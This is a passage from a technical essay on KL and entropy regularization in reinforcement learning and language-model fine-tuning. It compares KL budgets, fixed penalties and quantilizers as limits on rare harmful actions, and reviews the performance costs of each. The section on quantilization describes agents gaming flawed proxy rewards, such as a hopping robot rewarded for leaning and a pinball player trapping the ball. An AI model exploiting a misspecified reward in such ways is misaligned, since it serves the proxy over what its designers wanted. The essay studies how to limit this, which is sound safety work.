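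In the two-action example, where the second action is overestimated by 0.02 and β = 0.1, the bound on the loss is 0.002. The actual loss is 0.0005, a twentieth of what the greedy agent loses. The quadratic bound leaves out the reward that the softmax agent loses by randomizing, because it measures the loss from the regularized optimum.

The quadratic bound is tighter than the linear one only while δ is below 4β. For larger errors, the agent can lose nearly as much as a greedy one would, so a developer has to match the temperature to the size of the errors they expect.

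### Fewer samples for the same accuracy

Agents usually estimate values from random samples, and the typical error of an average of N samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A loss proportional to the error shrinks at the same rate, while a loss proportional to the squared error shrinks like 1/N, which researchers call a fast rate. To cut the loss to a tenth, the agent needs a hundred times as much data in the first case and ten times as much in the second.

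In a sequence of decisions, the loss becomes β times the KL divergence from the regularized optimum in each state, discounted and added up along the agent's path. A simple bound multiplies the single-step loss by the effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ). Liu improves on this for an agent with a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action. The agent draws N samples for each of K state-action pairs, estimates the transition probabilities and computes the regularized optimum of the estimated environment. Up to logarithmic factors, it comes within ε of the true regularized optimum once the total number of samples reaches about

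K H³ / (ε · max{ε, β})

plus a smaller term, KH, that does not depend on ε. If ε is larger than β, the main term is KH³/ε², the same as without regularization. If ε is smaller, it is KH³/(βε), which is smaller by a factor of β/ε. At β = 1 and a target of ε = 0.01, for example, the saving is a factor of 100.

Earlier fast rates for this setting contained H⁵ instead of H³. Adding up the worst possible error at each step would give H⁴. Liu reaches H³ because the Bellman equation links the errors in successive states, so they cannot each reach their worst case independently. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better when ε is small enough, even one that decides where to sample as it goes. The hard case is a choice between two states that give a reward of 1 per step until a rare, random exit. Their exit probabilities are almost equal, so the agent needs many samples to tell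 which state gives rewards for longer.

Liu simulated this case with H = 40 at four temperatures. As the number of samples per pair, N, grew, the loss fell first like 1/√N and then like 1/N. The change came near N = H³/β², which is 64,000 at β = 1. Between 100 and 30 million samples per pair, the loss stayed within a factor of 3.6 of the predicted value. On randomly generated problems, the loss was several orders of magnitude smaller than in the worst case.

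Heyang Zhao, Kaixuan Ji and their coauthors had already established the two regimes for single decisions, with matching lower bounds. In *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025) study agents that learn while acting, without a simulator, and add up the loss over all T rounds. The total grows with log T, whereas earlier analyses gave √T. Over 10,000 rounds, log T is about 9 and √T is 100, although the constant factors also matter.

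Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, study agents that learn from a fixed data set. Their first guarantee has a fast rate but contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/β), where H is the number of decisions in an episode. At H = 10 and β = 1, this factor exceeds 10⁴⁷, so the KL penalty alone gives no useful assurance at those values. The guarantee is only an upper bound, and the agent may do much better in practice. Hao, Jiang and Qiu remove the factor by adding pessimism, which lowers the estimates for actions that the data rarely include.

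The table compares the number of samples each guarantee requires. Here d measures the complexity of the set of functions the agent considers, and C measures how poorly the data cover the choices of the regularized optimum. In the rows below the first, H is the number of decisions in an episode.

| Source | Setting | Samples for a loss of ε, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Liu | Simulator | KH³/(ε · max{ε, β}) + KH |
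| Zhao and colleagues | Learning while acting, single decisions | d/(βε) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Learning while acting, sequences | H²d/(βε) |
| Hao and colleagues | Fixed data, no pessimism | exp(H(H + 1)/β) · H⁸KC/(βε) |
| Hao and colleagues | Fixed data, with pessimism | H⁷KC/(βε) |

These guarantees concern errors that more data would correct. Liu assumes that the agent knows the rewards exactly and must learn only the transitions. For single decisions, Zhao and colleagues let the agent learn the reward, but they assume that the noise averages to zero and that the true reward function is among the candidates. If a reward model measures the wrong thing, drawing more samples does not remove the error, so the fast rates do not help. The bound δ²/(2β) still holds, but only if δ includes the whole difference between the modeled reward and the reward people want.

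The more basic limitation is that all these results measure loss against the regularized optimum. For a uniform reference over n actions, that optimum can fall short of the best unregularized policy by βH log n. To come within ε of the best unregularized policy, an agent therefore needs a temperature of about ε/(H log n). This is below ε, so the slow regime applies and the number of samples returns to KH³/ε². As Liu notes, the fast rate disappears when regularization is used only to approximate the unregularized optimum.

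At the other extreme, where the penalty is strong, an agent can come close to the regularized optimum without learning anything. Liu proves that the reference policy is within H³/(8β) of that optimum. At H = 10 and β = 1,000, the gap is at most 0.125, compared with a maximum total reward of 10. The gap is small because the penalty leaves almost no room to improve on the reference. A developer who would be satisfied with the regularized optimum saves data, but one who wants the highest reward gets no better rate.

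### Averaging errors with a moving reference

Some algorithms penalize KL divergence from the agent's own previous policy instead of a fixed one. The reference then moves with every update. In 2020 Nino Vieillard and colleagues showed that such a penalty makes the agent average its value estimates over time. The reason is visible in the softmax formula. If Q_k is the estimate in round k, each update multiplies the current policy by exp(Q_k/β) and normalizes the result, so after k rounds

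π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp( (Q₁(a) + … + Q_k(a))/β )

The sum in the exponent is k times the average estimate, so the policy is the softmax policy for the average of all past estimates at temperature β/k. If the errors in different rounds are independent and have mean zero, they largely cancel in the average. After 100 rounds, the error in the average is typically a tenth of the error in a single round.

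Vieillard and colleagues proved that the agent's loss then depends on the size of the average error, multiplied by the effective horizon. The standard bounds for approximate value iteration instead depend on the sizes of the individual errors, which cannot cancel, and on the square of the horizon. Unlike the fast rates, this result measures loss against the unregularized optimum, which is possible because the policy becomes nearly greedy as the temperature falls.

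A moving reference keeps each update close to the previous policy but not to the starting policy, so it gives no lasting insurance against a reward that is wrong in the same way every time. The action in the earlier example has a reference probability of one in a million. If it is overestimated by 1 in every round and β = 0.1, an agent with a fixed reference takes it 2.2% of the time however long it trains. With a moving reference, the agent takes it 2.2% of the time after one round and 99.8% after two.

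The same difference affects smoothness. An error of δ in a single round moves the final policy by a total variation distance of at most δ/(2β), as before. An error of δ that recurs in all k rounds can move it by up to kδ/(2β), a bound that is uninformative once it reaches 1, the largest possible distance. A developer therefore needs to know which policy an algorithm's KL penalty is measured against.

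An algorithm can use both penalties at once. Suppose it penalizes departure from the fixed reference with weight β and departure from the current policy with weight c. The best next policy is then

π_{k+1}(a) ∝ π_k(a)^{1−w} · ( π₀(a) exp(Q_k(a)/β) )^w, where w = β/(β + c)

The second factor is the softmax policy that the agent would adopt with the fixed reference alone. Each update moves the current policy part of the way towards this softmax policy, on a logarithmic scale. Chen and Zhang (2026) use an update of this form in *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent*, where several players learn from a fixed data set. They prove that the players approach an equilibrium of the regularized game at a fast rate, up to a constant that depends on the structure of the game.

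Repeating the update gives a weighted average in which older estimates count for less. At w = 0.01, the average covers roughly the last 100 rounds, so independent errors still largely cancel. But the temperature now stays at β instead of falling towards zero. Averaging leaves a persistent error unchanged, but the fixed reference limits its effect as much as it would without the moving reference, so the agent in the example never takes the overestimated action more than 2.2% of the time.

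## The case for staying close to a trusted policy

Suppose an agent chooses among a thousand actions, one of them disastrous, and estimates that all are equally good. With an entropy bonus, it takes the disastrous action once in a thousand decisions at any temperature. With a KL penalty towards a reference policy that takes this action once in a million decisions, the agent takes it equally rarely. Both resulting policies have the same Lipschitz constant, so smoothness cannot explain the difference. On the third view of regularization, the safety comes from the reference policy. If a trusted policy almost never does something terrible, a policy close to it will rarely do so either, though how rarely depends on how the agent measures closeness.

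### From melodies to language models

In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. They first trained a network on melodies to predict the next note. Such networks tend to wander and repeat notes, so Jaques and colleagues trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. These rules do not capture everything that makes a melody pleasing, and they argued that hand-written rewards often cannot be fully trusted. They therefore kept a fixed copy of the original network as the reference. This reference contained what the network had learned from data, unlike the uniform reference that Fox and colleagues had used to counter overestimated values.

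The penalty has two parts:

KL(π‖π₀) = −Σ π(a) log π₀(a) − H(π)

The first part favours notes that are likely under the reference, and the second is an entropy bonus. Jaques and colleagues also tried a version without the entropy bonus. Its optimal policy is deterministic, so they had to add randomness afterwards to get varied melodies. Listeners found the melodies from the full method significantly more pleasing than those from the original network.

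Ziegler and colleagues used the same penalty for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a reward model on human judgments and penalized the policy for departing from the original language model. They used the penalty because it acts as an entropy bonus, keeps the policy where the reward model is still valid, and in some tasks supplies part of the goal. When people judged only the style of a text, for example, the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

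The practice is still in use, and according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reference is often the model after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). The reward usually comes at the end of a response, while the penalty applies at every token. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that the reference can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

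Developers chose these reference policies mainly for the quality of their writing. But the argument about disasters in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) requires only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes in question. The policy may be mediocre in every other respect.

### The reference as a prior

Levine's reading of control as inference, which treats the reference policy as the prior and the reward as evidence, also applies to whole responses. For a response x with reward r(x), the posterior is the regularized optimum πᵦ(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) applies this idea to language models and argues that it explains why the penalty works. On this view, πᵦ is the distribution developers want, and training approximates it, because maximizing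 the penalized objective is the same as minimizing the policy's KL divergence from πᵦ.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. It would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, and people would not want a model that produced only one text. Researchers have observed the resulting loss of fluency and variety in translation, summarization and story generation, among other tasks. Korbak and colleagues also point to a method that matches a target distribution without maximizing reward and performs about as well as KL-regularized training. They conclude that the penalized objective succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximizes reward.

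This is good evidence that the penalty preserves typical behaviour. It is weaker evidence about rare disasters, because a model can stay fluent and varied while a one-in-a-million response becomes a thousand times more common.

In the Bayesian reading, β also expresses how far to trust the reward. At β = 0.1, a difference of 1 in reward counts as evidence of 22,000 to 1 for the higher-reward response. A developer should ask whether the reward model deserves that much confidence. Korbak and colleagues note that human annotators in two projects agreed on only 68% and 72% of comparisons. They acknowledge that their account so far offers little guidance for choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why, in one set of experiments, reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training.

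Evidence can also be all-or-nothing. If a dialogue system must never curse, the posterior removes every response that contains a curse and scales up the others equally. If the reference policy meets such a requirement with probability m, each remaining response becomes 1/m times as likely as before.

### How rare a bad event stays

Let q be the probability of a bad event under the reference, and p its probability under the agent's policy. The event can be one action or any set of responses. Sorting all outcomes into two groups, bad and other, never increases the KL divergence. A policy with a KL budget of K must therefore satisfy

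p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log( (1 − p)/(1 − q) ) ≤ K

For q = 10⁻⁶, p can reach about 9.5% with a budget of one nat and about 76% with ten nats. With a budget of log(1/q), which is 13.8 nats here, p can reach 100%.

These limits are weak because KL divergence is an average. The agent can follow the reference about 90% of the time and concentrate all the allowed divergence in the rest. A safer reference helps little. If the event is a thousand times rarer under the reference, at q = 10⁻⁹, a limit of one nat still allows the agent to make it happen with probability 5.9%.

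A long response can also easily reach ten nats. The divergence of the whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token, so 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. This is why Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think about the total divergence.

A penalty with a fixed temperature gives a different limit. If rewards for a whole response lie between 0 and R, then exp(r/β) is at most exp(R/β) and Z is at least 1, so the regularized optimum satisfies

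p ≤ q · exp(R/β)

With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 2.2% for q = 10⁻⁶. With β = 0.05 it is 485, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability. The bound also requires a known range of rewards. The reward model that Ziegler and colleagues used starts as a random linear function of the language model's internal features. This function has no preset range, so a developer would have to impose one.

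Maximizing reward within a budget gives the same policy as maximizing it with a penalty, at whatever temperature β uses up the budget. If the reward is 1 for the bad event and 0 for everything else, a budget of one nat corresponds to a β of about 0.087, and the probability of the bad event reaches the full 9.5% that the budget allows. Lecture slides by Lambert show that Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, raising β when the divergence was too high and lowering it when it was too low. This controller doesn't fix β in advance, so a developer who uses it can rely only on the weaker limit for a budget.

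A fixed penalty often protects better than the bound q · exp(R/β) suggests. An event's probability can grow by a factor of at most exp(R/β)/Z, and Z is large when the reference often earns high rewards. If the reference's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Z is about 2,200 at β = 0.1, so no event can become more than about ten times as likely. Good ordinary responses also gain probability, which leaves less for a bad one. The protection is weakest on tasks where ordinary responses score close to zero and a bad response scores well.

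### Quantilizers

An agent can also limit how much more likely each action becomes, without any average. Jessica Taylor proposed such an agent, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.) The quantilizer ranks actions by estimated reward. It then draws one at random from the top fraction f of the reference, in proportion to the reference's probabilities. Every action in that fraction becomes 1/f times as likely, and all others drop to zero, apart from a possible adjustment at the boundary. Hence

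p ≤ q/f

A quantilizer with f = 0.1 is the reference policy conditioned on being in its own top tenth, so it is a posterior with an all-or-nothing likelihood. An event with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy has at most a one-in-100,000 chance under the quantilizer. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference is log(1/f), or 2.3 nats, but a KL limit of 2.3 nats alone would allow the same event a probability of about 20%.

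The table gives the highest probability that each rule allows for a bad event. A value of 1 means that the rule excludes nothing.

| Rule | q = 10⁻³ | q = 10⁻⁶ | q = 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL budget of 1 nat | 0.22 | 0.095 | 0.059 |
| KL budget of 10 nats | 1 | 0.76 | 0.52 |
| Penalty, β = 0.1, rewards 0 to 1 | 1 | 0.022 | 0.000022 |
| Penalty, β = 0.05, rewards 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Quantilizer, f = 0.1 | 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

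The same argument shows that for any cost that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/f times that of the reference, even if nobody knows which actions are costly. Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher estimated reward. If the whole cost falls on a single action, the guarantee requires the agent to take that action at most 1/f times as often as the reference does. Since the cost could fall on any action, this limit applies to all of them, and the agent does best by taking the highest-ranked actions as often as the limit allows, as Ryan Carey's post *when to use quantilization* explains. In the example with evenly spread rewards, the quantilizer with f = 0.1 earns 0.95 on average, while the softmax policy at β = 0.1 earns 0.90 with the same tenfold limit.

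The quantilizer tolerates much larger errors on rare actions than the KL penalty does. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty protects against an adversary that can overestimate an action with reference probability q = 10⁻⁶ by at most 1.38. The quantilizer's guarantee depends only on the average cost under the reference. If that average is 0.001, a quantilizer with f = 0.1 loses at most 0.01 on average, even if the rare action costs 1,000.

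MIRI presents the quantilizer as a form of satisficing, or seeking a good enough result instead of the best one. A common objection to satisficing is that building a powerful maximizer may be an easy way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer could also build one, but at most 1/f times as often as its reference would. GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something to build. An agent can approximate it by drawing many actions from the reference and choosing at random among the best-ranked ones, but a very small f requires very many draws.

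### Long sequences of decisions

The limit loosens quickly when an agent quantilizes each decision separately. With f = 0.1, ten decisions can make a particular sequence of actions 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the reference policy. Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the factor at 10, but it leaves the agent little room to improve on the reference at any single step.

Vanessa Kosoy's extension to finite Markov decision processes avoids some of this loss by assuming that harm depends on the states the agent visits and adds up over time. Let m(s) be the share of discounted time that the agent spends in state s, and m₀(s) the share for the reference. The agent maximizes

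average reward − λ · max over s of m(s)/m₀(s)

Here λ is the largest average hidden cost that the designers think the reference could incur. If m(s)/m₀(s) is at most 10 in every state, the agent's hidden cost is at most 10λ, so the true reward is guaranteed to be at least the objective. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that an agent with a full model of the environment can find the best such policy exactly in polynomial time.

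The guarantee depends on what the model's states include. A hundred payments of ordinary size can empty an account, but if the states leave out the balance, no state looks costly and the guarantee does not cover this harm.

### What each guarantee assumes about the reference

All the limits on p depend on q, so a developer has to know that the bad event is rare under the reference. Testing can show this only up to a point, because being 95% confident that q is below one in a million would take about three million samples with no bad events, and the developer would have to recognize the event if it occurred. The penalty also requires a known range of rewards. The quantilizer does not, and its guarantee for costs needs only the average cost of the reference's behaviour.

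That average can mislead when hidden effects are sometimes good. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) writes the true reward as the proxy reward plus a hidden part that averages at least −k under the reference. If the hidden part is never positive, the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/f. But suppose the hidden part is +100 for half of the reference's actions and −100 for the other half. The average is zero, so the reference looks harmless. If the −100 half scores better on the proxy, a quantilizer with f = 0.5 takes only those actions and loses 100 every time.

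If the part of the true utility that the proxy misses can be arbitrarily good or bad, only exact imitation of the reference policy has a guarantee. If the missed losses are limited but the missed benefits are not, either imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilization. The case for quantilizers therefore depends on the proxy erring mostly by leaving out harms.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. A one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. A pinball player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want. A car in a valley was rewarded for moving right instead of for finishing quickly. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the proxy in all three tasks, and the quantilizers earned more true reward. A quantilizer with f = 0.01 also did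 substantially better than imitation in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. Pinball was the only task where the theory gave a guarantee. The agents learned from a limited set of human demonstrations and only approximated a true quantilizer, which may explain some of the gap.

### Events that the reference rules out

Defenders of KL regularization have a reply to the weak numbers for KL budgets. Cohen and colleagues point out that an event that is impossible under the reference policy stays impossible under any policy with finite KL divergence from it, however large the budget. A limit on total variation distance doesn't guarantee this, and they prove that an agent under such a limit adds probability only to actions that are optimal for its flawed reward.

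The reply depends on probabilities being exactly zero. A language model normally computes token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a nonzero probability. A terrible response may therefore have a probability as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but not zero, and a KL budget of ten nats still allows it about 4.4% of the time. A fixed KL penalty keeps its probability negligible. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the probability can grow by a factor of at most about 22,000.

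A developer can set an action's probability to exactly zero by removing the action, for example by giving an agent no command that deletes files. This works even without regularization, so the KL penalty adds no protection against that action. The penalty is useful for harms that nobody can list in advance but that a trusted policy avoids. This protection relies on the trusted policy itself giving harmful actions small probabilities, and a model that has only learned to imitate that policy may give them larger ones.

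## The case that regularization costs too much performance

A penalty that keeps an agent from acting on false value estimates also keeps it from acting on true ones. At β = 0.1, the agent in the earlier example takes the one-in-a-million action only 2.2% of the time, even when its high estimate for that action is correct. Critics of regularization argue that this sacrifices too much performance, and several developers of language models now train without a KL penalty.

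### The most that regularization can cost

Let V(π) be the expected total discounted reward of a policy π, and H̄(π) the expected discounted sum of its entropies. With an entropy bonus, the regularized optimum πᵦ maximizes V + βH̄. On this objective it does at least as well as π*, the policy with the highest expected reward:

V(π*) + β · H̄(π*) ≤ V(πᵦ) + β · H̄(πᵦ)

With n actions, H̄ lies between 0 and log n/(1 − γ), which gives the bound mentioned earlier:

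V(π*) − V(πᵦ) ≤ β log n/(1 − γ)

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum discounted return is 100. At β = 0.1, the bound is 6.9 with two actions and 69 with a thousand.

For a KL penalty, the bound depends on the reference policy. Take a single decision in which the reference chooses the best action with probability q. An agent that always takes this action pays a penalty of β log(1/q). The regularized optimum scores at least as well on the penalized objective, and its expected reward is at least as high as its score, so

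loss ≤ β log(1/q)

This is also the largest overestimate that the penalty can offset, so as the action becomes rarer, the penalty can protect against larger errors but can also reduce performance more. Over a sequence of decisions, the bound on that loss is the discounted sum of β log(1/q) along the best policy's path.

If the reference policy never takes the best action, the regularized optimum never takes it either, at any temperature, so no finite bound of this kind exists.

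The bound is easiest to apply when a response is either right or wrong. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the whole response is treated as one action, the regularized optimum multiplies the reference policy's odds of success by exp(1/β). The table shows the resulting success rates.

| Reference's success rate | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
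| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.03% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0003% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

At β = 0.001, a typical value for reasoning models, the factor is exp(1000). The regularized optimum would solve almost every problem that the reference policy has any realistic chance of solving. So if such a small penalty lowers a model's accuracy, the cause must be the training process, since the optimum itself loses almost no accuracy.

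### Why a clear gap makes the loss small

These bounds cover the worst case, and the loss is often much smaller. With two actions, a uniform reference and a gap of g between their values, the softmax agent loses

g/(1 + exp(g/β))

Regularization causes no loss when the two actions have equal value. When their values differ by many multiples of β, the loss is close to zero because the agent rarely takes the worse action. The loss is greatest when the gap is about 1.28β, where it reaches only 0.28β, compared with a bound of β log 2, or 0.69β.

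A similar result holds with more actions. Suppose the best action beats every other by at least g, and g is at least β. Relative to the best action, an action that is worse by x has its reference odds multiplied by exp(−x/β), and it costs x whenever the agent takes it. The product x · exp(−x/β) falls as x rises above β, so the loss is greatest when every other action is worse by exactly g. This gives

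loss ≤ ((1 − q)/q) · g · exp(−g/β)

With ten equally likely actions, a gap of 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is 0.0004, while the general bound is 0.23. At β = 0.2, this bound rises to 0.06. A modest reduction in temperature can therefore remove most of the performance loss when the best action is clearly better than the others.

In a sequence of decisions, the gap between the best action and the others has to be in their soft Q-values, which include future entropy bonuses. With n actions, these bonuses can raise an action's value by up to γβ log n/(1 − γ), which is about 23 for ten actions at γ = 0.99 and β = 0.1. If the gap in ordinary value is smaller than that, an inferior action can have the higher soft Q-value because it leads to states where the agent can act more randomly without losing much reward.

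### Tasks that need precise actions

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) built a small example of this reversal in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*. An agent first chooses a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state, and any other number to a bad one. The agent then chooses a second number from the same range. In the good state, it earns 1 if this number lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and loses 20 otherwise. In the bad state, it loses 1 whatever it chooses.

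An agent that acts precisely earns 2 more in the good state than in the bad one. To earn that extra reward, it must keep its actions within a tenth of their range, which lowers its entropy by log 10, or 2.3 nats. At β = 1, the lost entropy outweighs the extra reward. After discounting, a choice that leads to the good state has a soft value of −0.603, compared with −0.304 for one that leads to the bad state. The exactly optimal regularized policy therefore enters the bad state about 57% of the time.

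The practical algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), did worse. It draws its actions from a bell-shaped distribution around one value, which it centred on the wrong half of the range, and it then ended in the bad state almost every time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each policy update and here had no entropy bonus, learned the right choice.

A lower β would fix this example. Precision reduces the regularized value by 2.3β, so the good state becomes the better choice once β falls below 2/2.3, or about 0.87. However, Zhang and colleagues prove that for any positive β, some rewards recreate the problem. A developer therefore needs to know how much precision a task requires before choosing β.

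They also prove that, in tasks with continuous actions, inserting extra states can make the regularized optimum follow any chosen policy, even the worst one, without changing the best unregularized policy. The failure comes from the objective, so more data or better exploration would not fix it. The result is compatible with the bound β log(1/q), because the construction can make the precise actions an arbitrarily small part of the range.

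Zhang and colleagues tested whether this happens in realistic control problems by comparing SAC and PPO on six simulated tasks. PPO did better on three that need precise control: keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting four rotor speeds, and making a four-legged robot walk. SAC could fly the quadrotor with simplified dynamics and fewer controls, but it failed with realistic dynamics.

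SAC and PPO differ in more than entropy, so this comparison alone doesn't isolate the cause. A modified algorithm, SAC-AdaEnt, gives cleaner evidence. It learns two sets of Q-values, one with future entropy bonuses and one without. Where the two sets disagree strongly about the available actions, it updates the policy with the second set. The table gives mean scores and standard deviations, with higher scores better. (Zhang and colleagues report PPO's results only as learning curves.)

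| Method | Vehicle | Quadrotor | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, β = 0.2 | −2,004 ± 868 | −475 ± 245 | 3,484 ± 324 |
| SAC, automatically adjusted β | −1,552 ± 637 | −667 ± 233 | 2,572 ± 901 |
| SAC-AdaEnt | −1,250 ± 725 | −248 ± 45 | 3,285 ± 958 |

Removing the misleading bonuses raised the quadrotor's negative score roughly halfway to zero. The vehicle also improved on average, although its results varied widely between runs. The same change improved soft Q-learning, another maximum-entropy algorithm, on both tasks. Adjusting one temperature for the whole task was less reliable, since it helped the vehicle but hurt the quadrotor.

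The results also give defenders of entropy regularization some support. SAC beat PPO on the other three tasks: a hopping robot, a two-link arm, and an agent that had to reach a goal behind a wall. In the last task, PPO's policy narrowed too early and the agent stayed in front of the wall, while entropy kept SAC exploring until it found a way around. The entropy bonus can therefore help an agent escape a poor solution, even though it can hide a precise action in a different task.

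SAC-AdaEnt also keeps the entropy term for the current action, even where it leaves out future entropy. A softmax policy over ordinary Q-values is still Lipschitz in those values, so an agent can behave smoothly without seeking out states where it can act randomly. But switching between the two sets of Q-values introduces a new discontinuity, because a small error near the threshold can change which set the agent uses.

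All these experiments used an entropy bonus. A KL penalty towards a skilled reference would penalize precision less. In the small example, if the reference chose the precise actions 90% of the time, the penalty for precision would fall from 2.3β to 0.11β. This answers the objection only where a skilled policy already exists.

### Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models usually have a capable reference, the model before reinforcement learning. They often train it with verifiable rewards, which come from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, reports that many developers dropped the KL penalty so that the models could learn more, and argues that verifiable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. If the checker is right, a large departure from the reference may mean that the model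 has learned a better method.

DAPO, a widely used algorithm from 2025, has no KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same year, kept one with a coefficient of β = 0.001. Lambert reports that, more recently, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that Moonshot AI's recipes for Kimi K2 through K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy. Some training software still includes the penalty, such as the open-source library Open-instruct, which fixes β at 0.05.

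A stated wish to speed up learning is weak evidence of how much the penalty hurts performance. Lambert and his coauthors measured the trade-off for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, and their results support both sides. A small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final recipe (β = 0).

Instead of using a KL penalty, many recent training recipes limit how far the model moves from the version that generated its training data. During long tasks with many tool calls, the model may change while data are still being collected, and differences between the generation and training software add to the mismatch. In TMax, instability grew when tasks ran beyond ten turns and was absent below five. To address the mismatch, the training methods for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 discard the training signal from tokens whose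 probabilities have shifted too much between the two versions.

This keeps individual updates stable but, like the moving references discussed earlier, gives no lasting protection against a persistently wrong reward.

Critics can point out that reinforcement learning often keeps a model fairly close to its starting point even without a penalty. Lambert cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues, who found that models trained on their own outputs tend to end up with a low KL divergence from the original model. In their experiments, this divergence also predicted how much of earlier tasks the models forgot. The finding explains why training without a penalty need not ruin a model. But a tendency to stay close does not limit how often rare and harmful responses can occur.

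### A penalty that delays collapse or stops learning

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, tested whether a stronger penalty could keep reasoning models from learning patterns that work on their training problems but not on others. They produced this failure by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, with DAPO until its accuracy on new problems began to fall. Its training reward kept rising, even though both measures checked only whether answers were correct.

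They then returned to the best version of the model, used it as the reference, and resumed training at several temperatures β. They tested the model on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and had it answer each one 32 times. Without a KL penalty, accuracy fell immediately. With β = 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, it improved briefly and then collapsed. With β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. The pattern was the same with two ways of estimating the KL divergence. When they used the original base model as the reference, performance deteriorated quickly.

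Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse at low temperatures to the direction of the KL divergence. KL(π‖π₀) is large when the policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference, but it increases little when the policy stops giving responses that are common under the reference. Suppose the reference splits its probability equally between two methods of solving a problem. A policy that keeps only one method has a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07. The divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π₀‖π), is infinite. In the experiment, raising β reduced KL(π‖π₀) sharply but reduced KL(π₀‖π) much more slowly.

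They attribute the stagnation at β = 1 to the penalty suppressing useful and harmful changes alike. But the policy could still improve before reaching the regularized optimum. DAPO divides each reward by the standard deviation among responses to the same problem, which makes a correct answer worth at least 2 more than a wrong one. If a whole response counts as one action, the optimum at β = 1 multiplies the odds of success by at least exp(2), or 7.4. That would raise the success rate on a training problem from 37% to at least 81%. The stagnation therefore suggests that the penalty slowed learning or weakened its transfer to new problems.

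The sweep also tested no value between β = 0.1, where training still collapsed, and β = 1, where it stalled. A value in that tenfold gap might have worked better. Huang and colleagues ran the sweep with one model and judged it on one small set of problems, so it doesn't show that every KL penalty either fails to prevent collapse or stalls training.

Huang and colleagues' method, ARMOR, keeps the reference but removes the penalty. For each problem, it adds one correct response from the reference to the fifteen or so that the current model generates, so that methods that worked stay in the training data. It also changes the objective to train the model as part of a mixture with the reference. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 37.1% to 43.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 37.0% to 48.1% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Huang and colleagues selected the checkpoints by their scores on this test, which may exaggerate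 the gains. Accuracy also rose on two other mathematics tests that they did not use for selection. Generating responses took about 25% more compute.

This result supports staying close to a trusted policy more than it supports unrestricted optimization. Adding the reference policy's correct answers was enough to stabilize training, even with the ordinary DAPO objective. Without those answers, the new objective reached a higher peak and then collapsed. The usual penalty did perform poorly here, as critics say, but the reference policy was still useful.

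Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that a KL penalty counteracts collapse without removing its cause. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, a second correct answer 20% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Under a simple model of training, the gap between the correct answers widens because each answer's update is proportional to its current probability. The widening slows as wrong answers disappear. A KL penalty opposes the widening and, at the optimum, would restore the reference policy's ratio between equally good answers, but a small penalty pushes only weakly toward that ratio.

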